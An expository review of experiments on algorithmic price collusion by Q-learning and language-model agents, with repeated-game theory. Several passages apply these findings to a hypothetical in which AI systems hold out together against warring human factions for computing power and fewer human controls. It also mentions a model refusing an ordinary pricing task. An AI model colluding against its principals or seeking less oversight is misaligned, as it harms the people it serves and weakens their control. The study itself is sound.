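# Experiments on collusion among reinforcement-learning and language-model agents, and what they imply for AIs bargaining with warring human factions

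## Collusion, repeated games and the faction case

Algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms that set prices for rival sellers charge more than competition would allow, although nobody designed them to do so. Economists study it mostly in simulated markets, where they set costs and demand and so can calculate the competitive price exactly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a simulated market that many later experiments reuse. Their sellers were Q-learning agents, which are simple trial-and-error algorithms, and they learned to keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, also got high prices in much the same market, using large language models that were given a goal and a history and chose a price each round.

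Pricing software is common enough for algorithmic collusion to matter outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. It also cites a study of German petrol stations. Margins rose by 28 percent in local two-seller markets once both sellers had adopted the software, while prices in local monopolies did not change. This difference suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, which the monopolists did not face.

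Most of this research is concerned with antitrust law. A similar question is whether AI systems serving opposing sides in a human conflict would compete to offer help on good terms or would all demand a lot in return. The experiments study repeated markets, so any answer drawn from them is an inference, and it depends on what collusion is and what sustains it.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and profit gain

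Suppose two shops sell the same good, set their prices at the same time, and every buyer goes to the cheaper shop. Whenever the price is above cost, either shop can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so prices fall to cost. If the goods are differentiated, some buyers prefer one shop even when it charges a little more, so each shop keeps a margin. The competitive price is then above cost, but it is still the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing only its own price.

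The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is higher than the competitive price. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains that competing firms would all earn more if they raised prices together, but a firm that raises its price alone loses profit.

In the standard market of the experiments, two sellers offer differentiated products that cost 1 per unit to make. A seller that charges p has an attractiveness score of

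x = e^(4(2 − p))

and its sales equal its own score divided by the sum of both scores plus 1, where the 1 stands for the option of buying from neither. Its profit is (p − 1) times its sales. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, who rebuilt this market, give its competitive price as about 1.473 and its monopoly price as about 1.925. The rest follows by arithmetic:

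| What the sellers do in one round | Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 and 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 and 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 makes its best undercut | 1.662 and 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Both sellers earn about 50 percent more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. But each is tempted to undercut the other, because a seller that drops its price to 1.662 earns 22 percent more for one round, while its rival earns less than it would at the competitive price.

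Researchers report results on a scale between the two benchmarks. The profit gain, written Δ, is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so Δ is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. Average profits of 0.320 in the market above would mean a Δ of about 0.85.

Some papers, including Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's, place the price on the 0-to-1 scale instead of the profit. The two measures differ because profit rises more slowly as the price nears the monopoly level, so a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices already gives a Δ of about 0.71. A small Δ also does not necessarily indicate collusion. The Q-learning agents choose from a grid of 15 prices that excludes the exact competitive price, and Calvano and colleagues note that agents that settle on the nearest grid price above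 it would show a Δ of about 0.12 without colluding.

### Tacit and explicit collusion, and two definitions

Sellers collude explicitly when they keep prices high through an agreement they have communicated, and tacitly when they do so by reacting to one another without communicating. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) warn that the term "tacit collusion" can mislead lawyers, because it need not involve collusion in the legal sense. Economists use the word "collusion" only because the resulting prices may look like a cartel's.

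The law treats explicit and tacit collusion very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, requires an agreement, and Harrington observes that plaintiffs who prove one nearly always have evidence of an overt act of communication. He concludes that pricing programs that arrive at high prices on their own do not break the law as it stands. Sethi (2026) disagrees in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the assumptions behind tolerating tacit collusion among companies do not hold for algorithms. Little of this dispute applies to a war, where no competition authority is likely to have much say. The economics might apply, and the important disagreement there is about what counts as collusion.

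Harrington defines collusion strictly, as firms' use of strategies that contain a reward-punishment scheme. A firm that keeps its price high can expect the others to do the same, and a firm that cuts its price can expect low prices from them in return. High prices alone do not qualify. For example, firms that persuade a government to impose a price floor get supracompetitive prices without colluding. Harrington compares a collusive strategy to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty for a breach has to outweigh the gain, and it has to be credible, meaning that the firms supposed to impose it would find it in their own interest to do so when the time came.

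The broad definition does not require the scheme. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn proposed in 2024 to count any supracompetitive outcome as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms bring it about and no human designed them to do so. Fish and colleagues quote and adopt this proposal. Harrington is thus an author of both definitions. He and his co-authors offered the broad one as provisional because they thought a more precise one would be premature.

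The argument for the broad definition is that buyers pay the same either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) also adopts this definition, and quotes another 2024 paper by Abada and colleagues on the point that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning process produces them. The argument for the strict definition concerns whether the high prices would last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so high prices that result from such a failure would be of little concern to an antitrust authority. High prices sustained by a working threat are a more serious concern, because no seller can do better by abandoning them.

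For AIs that bargain with factions, the strict definition seems more useful, though this is a judgement that depends on how capable the AIs are. If high terms last only because no system has tried a lower offer, a capable system will presumably try one eventually. But if every system expects retaliation for a lower offer, the high terms could last even among very capable systems. Researchers dispute whether Q-learning agents meet the strict definition. Calvano and colleagues hold that they do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm the high prices but deny that a punishment scheme supports them, because such a scheme would have to respond to departures from a set path and make those departures unprofitable.

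### When a threat is enough

Economists test whether a threat can keep prices high by comparing two streams of profit. Suppose two sellers compete over repeated rounds with no known end, and each sees the other's price after each round. Both follow the grim-trigger strategy, the simplest reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller charges the high price as long as everyone has done so and charges the competitive price forever once anyone has charged less.

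Let H be a seller's one-round profit when both charge the high price, U its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and C its profit when both charge the competitive price. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the seller gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If the seller keeps to the high price, it earns

H + δH + δ²H + … = H / (1 − δ)

If it undercuts, it earns U once and C in every later round:

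U + δC + δ²C + … = U + δC / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when H / (1 − δ) ≥ U + δC / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives H ≥ (1 − δ)U + δC, and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

**δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − C)**

or in words, the undercutting profit minus the collusive profit, divided by the undercutting profit minus the competitive profit. As long as nobody has cut, the seller faces the same choice in every round, so a seller that would not gain by cutting today would not gain by planning to cut later.

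In the standard market the threshold for δ is (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223), or 0.39 with unrounded figures. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40 percent. Their agents have a δ of 0.95, far above the threshold. With that δ, keeping the monopoly price is worth 6.75 to a seller over all future rounds, while undercutting it once and then competing forever is worth 4.65. If sellers discounted the future only because they could earn interest on their money, the interest rate would have to exceed 150 percent per round before a price cut became more profitable.

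The threshold is low because a price cut brings in an extra 0.074 only once, while each later round at competitive prices costs the seller 0.115. The punishment does not need to last forever in this market. If the sellers returned to the monopoly price after a single round of competitive prices, a cut would still not pay for any δ above roughly 0.65. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because the punishments they report are mostly short.

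Collusion is harder to sustain in some other markets. When products are identical, a seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market. With two sellers, it doubles its profit for one round and earns nothing afterwards. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1/2 for that case and 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which is 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. More sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to gain by undercutting.

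The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem, which *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states and extends. If the players of an endlessly repeated game are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Patient sellers can therefore sustain monopoly prices forever, competitive prices forever, or many outcomes in between.

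A threat to return to the competitive price is also credible, because once everyone charges that price, no seller has a reason to charge anything else. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this version of the theorem to the economist James Friedman. Harsher punishments, with prices below the competitive level, can support more outcomes, but sellers then need a further reason to carry them out.

This works only if the game has no known last round. If everyone knows which round is the last, the sellers undercut each other in that round because no punishment can follow. Since they will compete in the last round whatever happens in the round before, they can't use the threat of competition to prevent undercutting in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin give the prisoner's dilemma as the classic example, but add that anecdotes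 and experiments both suggest that players nonetheless cooperate when there are many rounds.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium a given group of sellers will reach. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little help on this point. This is the main reason to run experiments. In the standard market, a discount factor of 0.95 makes the monopoly price possible, but only an experiment can show whether agents reach it.

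### The faction case

Suppose two human factions are at war, or close to it, and each relies on AI systems for work it could do only slowly or badly by itself, such as planning operations, running supply lines or finding flaws in the enemy's software. The AIs have aims of their own and help in exchange for something they want, such as computing power, legal protection, fewer human controls or a say in the settlement after the war. A faction that dislikes one system's terms can turn to another, so a system that wants the work has reason to undercut the rest by asking for slightly less. This pushes the terms down toward the least that any of the AIs would accept. But if every capable system on both sides holds out for terms favourable to the AIs, neither faction can get a better offer elsewhere. Each must accept those terms or fight on without help against an enemy that may accept them. A common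 front would thus get the AIs better terms, much as two shops make more profit when both keep their prices high. This parallel is an inference, and it has a weak point. A pricing agent in the experiments raises prices for the firm it works for, at the expense of outside customers, whereas an AI that holds out in a war does so at the expense of the faction it is supposed to serve.

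## Q-learning agents that learn to keep prices high

The Q-learning agents in the standard market start with no knowledge of costs, demand or each other, and nobody tells them about reward-punishment schemes. If they learn such a scheme anyway, collusion requires neither communication nor an understanding of the market. From this, one could infer that AI systems bargaining with factions might come to hold out together without any of them planning to. Calvano and colleagues give the best evidence that simple learners can learn such schemes, because they examined how their agents respond to a price cut as well as the prices they charge.

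### How a Q-learning agent learns

The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. In the standard market, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the price the agent charges next. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 15 actions, so the table has 3,375 entries. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is the agent's current estimate of the discounted profit it will earn from now on if it charges price a in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards.

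Each round, the agent finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit and the new state, and revises the one entry it has just used:

**new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest entry in the new state's row]**

The expression in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the agent's current position. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward that estimate. The agent learns nothing if α is 0, and if α is 1 the new estimate replaces the old entry entirely.

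Take an agent with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose that both sellers charged 1.93 in the last round, the grid price nearest the monopoly price. In the row for that state, let the entry for charging 1.93 again be 6.38 and the entry for undercutting to 1.66 be 6.40. The agent undercuts, because 6.40 is higher, and earns 0.414. Suppose that the highest entry in the row for the new state, (1.66, 1.93), is only 6.00. The fresh estimate is then 0.414 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.114, and the entry for undercutting becomes

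0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.114 = 6.357

This is below 6.38. The next time both sellers have charged 1.93, the agent will charge 1.93 again unless it happens to be exploring.

The agent has no model of its rival and no concept of punishment, but punishment can still deter it from undercutting. If the rival usually responds to the prices (1.66, 1.93) by charging less, the entries in that row fall, and the update rule passes part of the decrease back to the entry for undercutting.

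An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would never find out whether it had misjudged the other prices. Calvano and colleagues' agents therefore pick a price at random in round t with probability e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly exploration fades. With a β of 0.000004, the probability of a random choice is about 67 percent after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million.

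Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will converge to the best possible strategy. That guarantee fails when two agents learn at the same time, because each agent's environment includes the other's changing behaviour. The agents might never settle, or might settle on poor strategies, and researchers can only find out by running them.

### How the sessions ended

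Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with each of 100 values of β, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They counted a session as settled once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 rounds when the agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

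The average profit gain Δ was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination of α and β, so high profits did not depend on a lucky choice of these learning settings, at least within the range tested. Prices were almost always above the competitive price but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

For a closer look, the researchers chose α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, which lets an agent try each entry of its table about 20 times through random exploration alone. The sessions at this setting ended in different ways:

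| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average Δ | Share of these in which each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.87 | 68.6% |
| Each agent charges a different constant price | 36.6% | 0.86 | 66.1% |
| Prices repeat every two rounds | 23.8% | 0.85 | 29.4% |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.79 | 2.5% |
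| All sessions | 100% | 0.85 | 50.5% |

The last column comes from a check that is not possible with human subjects. The researchers know each agent's final strategy completely, so they can calculate the other agent's best response and compare it with what that agent does. In about half the sessions, neither agent could have gained by changing its own strategy. In the rest, the agents were close to their best responses. Averaged over all sessions, they lost only about 0.2 percent of their discounted profit by not playing the best response, and some of that loss arises only because the grid does not contain the exact best price.

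The sessions in which each agent was best-responding to the other had an average Δ of 0.854, against 0.849 for all sessions. This is strong evidence that the agents don't price high by mistake. If mistakes had kept prices up, prices should have been lower in the sessions where neither agent was making one.

The check covers only the states that the agents reach once they have settled. In states they no longer visit, their responses are less exact, and they almost never play a best response in all 225 states, although the average loss from this over all states is below 2 percent. Harrington's strict definition also requires the punishment to be credible. The evidence that the agents have no reason to cut prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that each would be right to punish a cut.

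### Forcing one agent to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues then tested whether a threat keeps the agents from undercutting. After a session had settled, they forced one agent to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. From the next round on, both agents followed their learned strategies again.

When one agent cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own. Both then charged low prices for a while and gradually raised them again, usually returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that cut first ended up with a lower discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

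In sessions that settled at a price of 1.78, when one agent cut its price, the other lowered its next price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The agent that had cut then charged slightly more than that. This punishment is mild, since both prices stayed above the competitive price of 1.473.

The punishment is still enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Under the standard market's profit formula, each seller earns about 0.322 per round at a price of 1.78. The best one-round cut, to about 1.62, raises the cutting seller's profit to 0.354, a gain of roughly 0.03. In the next round, with both prices near 1.54, that seller earns only about 0.250, which is 0.07 less than before the cut. This loss is more than twice the gain, and the slow return to 1.78 adds to it. Calvano and colleagues put the total loss at 3 to 4 percent of discounted profits.

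When the researchers forced one agent to make a small price cut, both agents went lower still in the next round before they came back up. This is hard to explain without punishment. If the agents were simply drifting back to a resting point, as any stable system does after a disturbance, their prices would have started to rise at once. The agent that made the cut also lowered its own price further as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues infer that it had learned to expect the punishment.

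They also found a correlation of 0.76 between the harshness of punishments and profits across learning settings. This is consistent with their interpretation but does not prove it, because settings that help agents learn could raise both.

The grim-trigger strategy never appeared. Agents that explore will eventually cut a price by accident, and two grim-trigger agents would then be stuck at low prices until both happened to explore higher ones at the same time. The agents instead learned to recover from price cuts, and in 92 percent of sessions they would return to their usual prices from any of the 225 possible price pairs. A common front among AIs that bargain with warring factions would presumably need the same property, because some system is bound to offer better terms eventually, through error or under pressure.

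### Agents that cannot punish or do not value the future

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, agents should compete when they cannot threaten each other or have little reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases.

One experiment removed the agents' memory. An agent that does not know last round's prices cannot respond to a price cut, so no reward-punishment scheme is possible. Profits fell to only slightly above what the price grid alone would produce.

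In the other, they lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, and the average Δ dropped from over 80 percent to 16 percent. About 12 of those 16 points could come from the grid. A δ of 0.35 is below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.39, so the threat of returning to competition is too weak to protect the monopoly price.

An older experiment shows why these checks matter. According to Calvano and colleagues, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning agents choose quantities instead of prices and also got results less competitive than the one-round equilibrium. But their agents held back output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Collusion cannot explain that, so the agents may have failed to learn. In the standard market, by contrast, removing memory made the agents nearly competitive.

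When δ fell below 0.35, Δ rose again slightly, although in theory it should have kept falling. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because a lower δ also changes the effective speed of learning. If so, imperfect learning can raise prices a little in this market too. But the two checks still count against Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's view, because a general failure to learn should not disappear just when threats stop working.

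### More sellers, unequal sellers and unstable markets

The average Δ fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Theory allows collusion in all these cases. Even when products are identical, four sellers need a δ of only 0.75 to sustain it, and the agents have 0.95. Part of the fall comes from the difficulty of learning, because the table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three agents more time to explore, Δ rose to nearly 75 percent. Punishments tended to be longer and harsher with three or four sellers than with two.

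People seem to find it harder to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues quote a survey of early laboratory experiments which found that human sellers often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in groups of four or more. Some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups. Werner (2025) put people and self-learning algorithms in the same simulated market and found that markets can become more collusive when algorithms set the prices instead of humans. In two-seller markets, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition only when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

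Economists usually expect differences between firms to hinder collusion, because the firms must agree on how to share the profit as well as on prices. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering the second seller's unit cost in steps from 1 to 0.25. At a cost of 0.25, the second seller would serve 72 percent of the two sellers' customers under competition. Δ fell only from 85 to 71 percent.

The agents' division of the gains favoured the high-cost seller. At the widest cost gap, its profit rose 44 percent more than the low-cost seller's, relative to what each would have earned under competition. This division reduces joint profit, which is highest when the low-cost seller expands and the high-cost seller shrinks. The agents have no way to compensate each other for such a shift. Calvano and colleagues conclude that unequal costs lead the agents to coordinate on an arrangement with a lower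 joint profit, but do not make coordination harder.

AI systems on opposite sides of a war would probably differ in what they can do and in what they would give up by helping. The result gives some reason to think that such differences would weaken collusion between them without ending it. But the inference is weak, because the two learners differed only in their costs.

Random changes in demand lowered Δ modestly, to 80 percent with small shocks and 70 percent with larger ones, even though the agents could not see a shock before setting their prices. Δ fell further, to below 60 percent, when one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. In that setting, fewer than a tenth of sessions ended in mutual best responses, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

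Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in a single firm's costs, and they list this as an open problem. If such changes were possible, a seller that saw a rival's price fall would have to work out whether the rival was undercutting it or just had lower costs. If it guessed wrong, it would either punish an innocent price cut or let undercutting go unpunished. The same difficulty could arise among AIs in a war, where one system might accept less because its situation had changed.

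Other variations mattered less. Δ was still above 77 percent with identical products and about 70 percent with a grid of 100 prices. The starting values in the table had some effect on Δ, which was lowest when they suited a competitive or a grim-trigger rival but always stayed well above 70 percent.

### Sellers that take turns

In the standard market, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning agents take turns instead, so that each price holds for two rounds and the other seller responds in between. He argues that this is closer to how pricing software works, since competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same time. It may also be closer to bargaining, where a party usually knows the last offer before making the next.

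Klein's market is simpler in other respects. The two products are identical and cost nothing to make, all buyers go to the cheaper seller, and prices lie between 0 and 1. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per round. Each agent's only input is its rival's current price, so with seven possible prices its table has just 49 entries.

Klein's benchmark for competition is an equilibrium in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price and the process starts again. Each seller earns an average of about 0.061 per round. This benchmark is more demanding than the one-round equilibrium, where prices are at or just above cost.

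Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each. In 667 of them, profits ended above this benchmark and neither agent could gain by changing its strategy. The agents had settled on the monopoly price in 241 of those 667. Klein then applied Calvano and colleagues' test to these 241 runs, forcing one agent to undercut the other. The cut set off a downward spiral of prices, and the agent that made it lost more than it gained. After a few rounds, prices returned to the monopoly level.

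This return looks gradual when averaged over the runs, but in each run the price jumped back up all at once. The curve is smooth only because the jumps came in different rounds. *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) criticizes simulation studies in general for what their averages conceal. Using a market with alternating moves, it shows that average prices and profits can hide a variety of prices, cycles and collusive regimes.

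When Klein gave the agents 25 prices to choose from instead of seven, almost no runs ended in mutual best responses. Prices repeatedly fell in small steps and then jumped. In each run, the same agent always made the costly move of raising its price first, while the other undercut it and earned more. Profits were still above the benchmark on average. These results meet the broad definition of algorithmic collusion but mostly not the strict one, because one of the two agents could have done better with a different strategy.

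Klein's results thus support Calvano and colleagues' main finding that agents can learn a working reward-punishment scheme by trial and error, and can do so in more than one kind of market. They also suggest that the scheme is easiest to learn when there are few options. A wartime bargain could have many terms, and agents as simple as these would probably not coordinate on them.

### The time it takes to learn

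Calvano and colleagues calculate that the several hundred thousand rounds of learning would take several years or more, even if a round lasted only a few minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical analysis published in *Management Science*, finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

Profits begin to rise long before the agents have settled, and firms could train their software in simulation before using it. Such training would help only if what an agent learns with one rival carries over to another. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing fully trained agents with new partners and switching exploration off. The average Δ fell at once from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level than before.

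The agents had therefore learned mostly how to cooperate with one particular partner. AI systems that first met on opposite sides of a war would be like the newly paired agents, and if they learned in the same way, they would compete at first. How soon they stopped would depend on how quickly they could adapt to each other.

Q-learning is slow because each result updates only one entry in its table, leaving its estimates for similar prices unchanged. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalize from one price to similar ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning agents learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning agents did, but only in some runs. Q-learning's slowness is therefore due at least partly to the algorithm, but the study does not settle how reliably the faster learners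 collude.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom reveal what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In the 2020 working-paper version, they report that adoption raised margins by 9 percent on average, and only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, the 28 percent rise already mentioned occurred only when both adopted the software, and margins did not change when only one did. Klein points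 out that the increase came gradually, as one would expect if the programs had to learn to coordinate. But the study does not examine how the software works, so it cannot show whether the programs punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues also find little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

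## Language-model agents that price high without training

Q-learning agents look impractical partly because they have to learn everything in the market itself and adapt again to each new partner. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text before it sets its first price, and that text presumably covers business strategy and price wars. Fish and colleagues asked whether agents built on such models would charge high prices without market training or instructions to do so. If they do, it is less safe to assume that AI systems meeting for the first time on opposite sides of a war would begin by competing.

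### What each agent sees

The market is the standard one, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Fish and colleagues multiplied the quantities by 100, because a model probably handles "80.4 units sold" better than "0.804 units sold". Each seller therefore earns 22.29 per round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. They also varied the currency scale between runs, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. A run lasts 300 rounds.

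Each agent receives a new prompt in each round. The prompt contains general instructions, the unit cost, and a price above which no customer would buy, equal to 2.34 times the monopoly price. It also lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. The prompt does not include the demand formula or the rival's profit, and nothing in it indicates that the rival is also a program.

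A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so each agent writes notes to itself. Before setting a price, it explains its reasoning and updates two files, one for plans and one for insights, which then appear in its next prompt. The two agents cannot read each other's notes, so they can communicate only through prices. In a trial with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

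The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4. Fish and colleagues had first tested five models as lone sellers, reasoning that a model that could not price well alone would be no use in an experiment with a rival. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, refused to finish the task in two of its three runs.

### Two instruction texts

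The researchers wrote two versions of the general instructions, a profit text and an undercutting text. Both make the user's long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit text also includes the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting text allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither text mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

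Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each text and averaged the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level with both texts, but they were much higher with the profit text, and total profits there came close to the monopoly level. Some of these prices were above the monopoly price. A well-informed cartel would not have chosen them, because both sellers could have earned more by charging less.

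Under the undercutting text, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit 28.6, so the profit gain Δ was about 0.55. If both sellers had charged a steady 1.689, Δ would have been about 0.68. The actual figure is presumably lower because prices varied between sellers, rounds and runs.

The undercutting text seems to have lowered prices by changing what the agents paid attention to, rather than by telling them something they did not know. When the researchers asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales, agents with either text answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

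Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly and when one seller had a quality advantage. They also stayed high when one agent had the profit text and the other had the undercutting text. The agent with the undercutting text charged less and earned more than its rival. The agent with the profit text charged less than such agents did when they faced each other. This result suggests that if factions gave their AI systems different instructions, the systems might all still ask for more than competition would allow, but the one asking for the least would do better than the others.

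Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient, since impatient sellers should find it harder to collude. They changed the undercutting text to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. The agents' plans were 1.7 times more likely to mention price wars, perhaps because any talk of the future made the model consider it more. But this is a weak test of patience, because even a seller patient enough to collude prefers earlier profit.

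Wording had an even larger effect in an auction. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single round, competition would drive both bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. Agents earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average when their instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, but only 0.6 percent when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

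### Inserting a sentence into an agent's plans

Language-model agents write down reasons for their prices, but those reasons may not be what drives the prices. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars among the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. By an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of them were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of these came from agents given the profit text, which also set higher prices. This correlation does not show that concern about price wars raises prices, because the profit text could have caused both.

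To separate the two, the researchers used a method they call implantation. They restored a finished run to the moment before a particular round and replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about price wars. One such sentence began "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They also erased the agent's insights, which might have contradicted the new plan. They then compared the price the agent set with the price in the same round of the original run.

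They did this with three sentences, in all 42 runs, for both agents and for each round from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 observations. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus cost), but 0.039 out of 0.925 is closer to 4 percent. The rise was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting text and 0.020 for agents with the profit text. They infer that the profit text already inclined agents to avoid price wars, even when the agents' plans did not mention price wars.

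The added sentence, rather than the erasure of the insights, probably changed the prices. In a second implantation, the researchers erased the insights in the same way but inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both this fall and the equal rise in the first case.

The method therefore shows that the written plans influence prices in the direction a human reader would expect, but it does not establish that fear of price wars explains most of the gap between the competitive price and the prices agents charged. The effect is small compared with that gap, the test covers only the first few rounds, and fewer than 0.3 percent of sentences in the original plans mention price wars.

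### How agents respond to a rival's last price

A reward-punishment scheme requires sellers to respond to each other. Fish and colleagues looked for such responses in rounds 101 to 300 with a regression, a statistical estimate of how each agent's price depended on other quantities:

**price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price**

The constant differs between agents and runs, so the regression compares each agent only with itself. A positive b means an agent's price rises or falls with its rival's earlier price. A positive a means these changes fade over several rounds instead of disappearing at once.

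| Instruction text | a (own last price) | b (rival's last price) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit text | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Undercutting text | 0.280 | 0.022 |

Both numbers are larger under the profit text, which fits the idea that stronger rewards and punishments support higher prices. But the responses are weak. If a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit text would lower its next price by only about 0.01. For the undercutting text, the estimate of b is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers disagree about whether these agents punish undercutting. The regression cannot settle this because it uses only prices that the agents chose themselves, without forced price cuts like those in Calvano and colleagues' test.

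### Newer models

The main data date from December 2023 and January 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. More capable models might recognise that undercutting pays in the short run, or they might be better at keeping prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and set it to reason at length before answering.

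The average price over 21 runs was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both well above the competitive price. The average profit was 27.2 (a Δ of about 0.43) and the median 29.2 (a Δ of about 0.60). GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4, thus also priced high, though its profits were further from the monopoly level. The researchers used only the profit text, so they did not test whether GPT-5.2 would also price high when its instructions mention undercutting. They report that a follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in several other models, including some from Anthropic and Google.

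An independent replication found a weaker effect. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, kept the market, prompts and notes but replaced GPT-4 with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit text again led to higher prices than the undercutting text. Under the profit text, 16 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only one ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting text, 6 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

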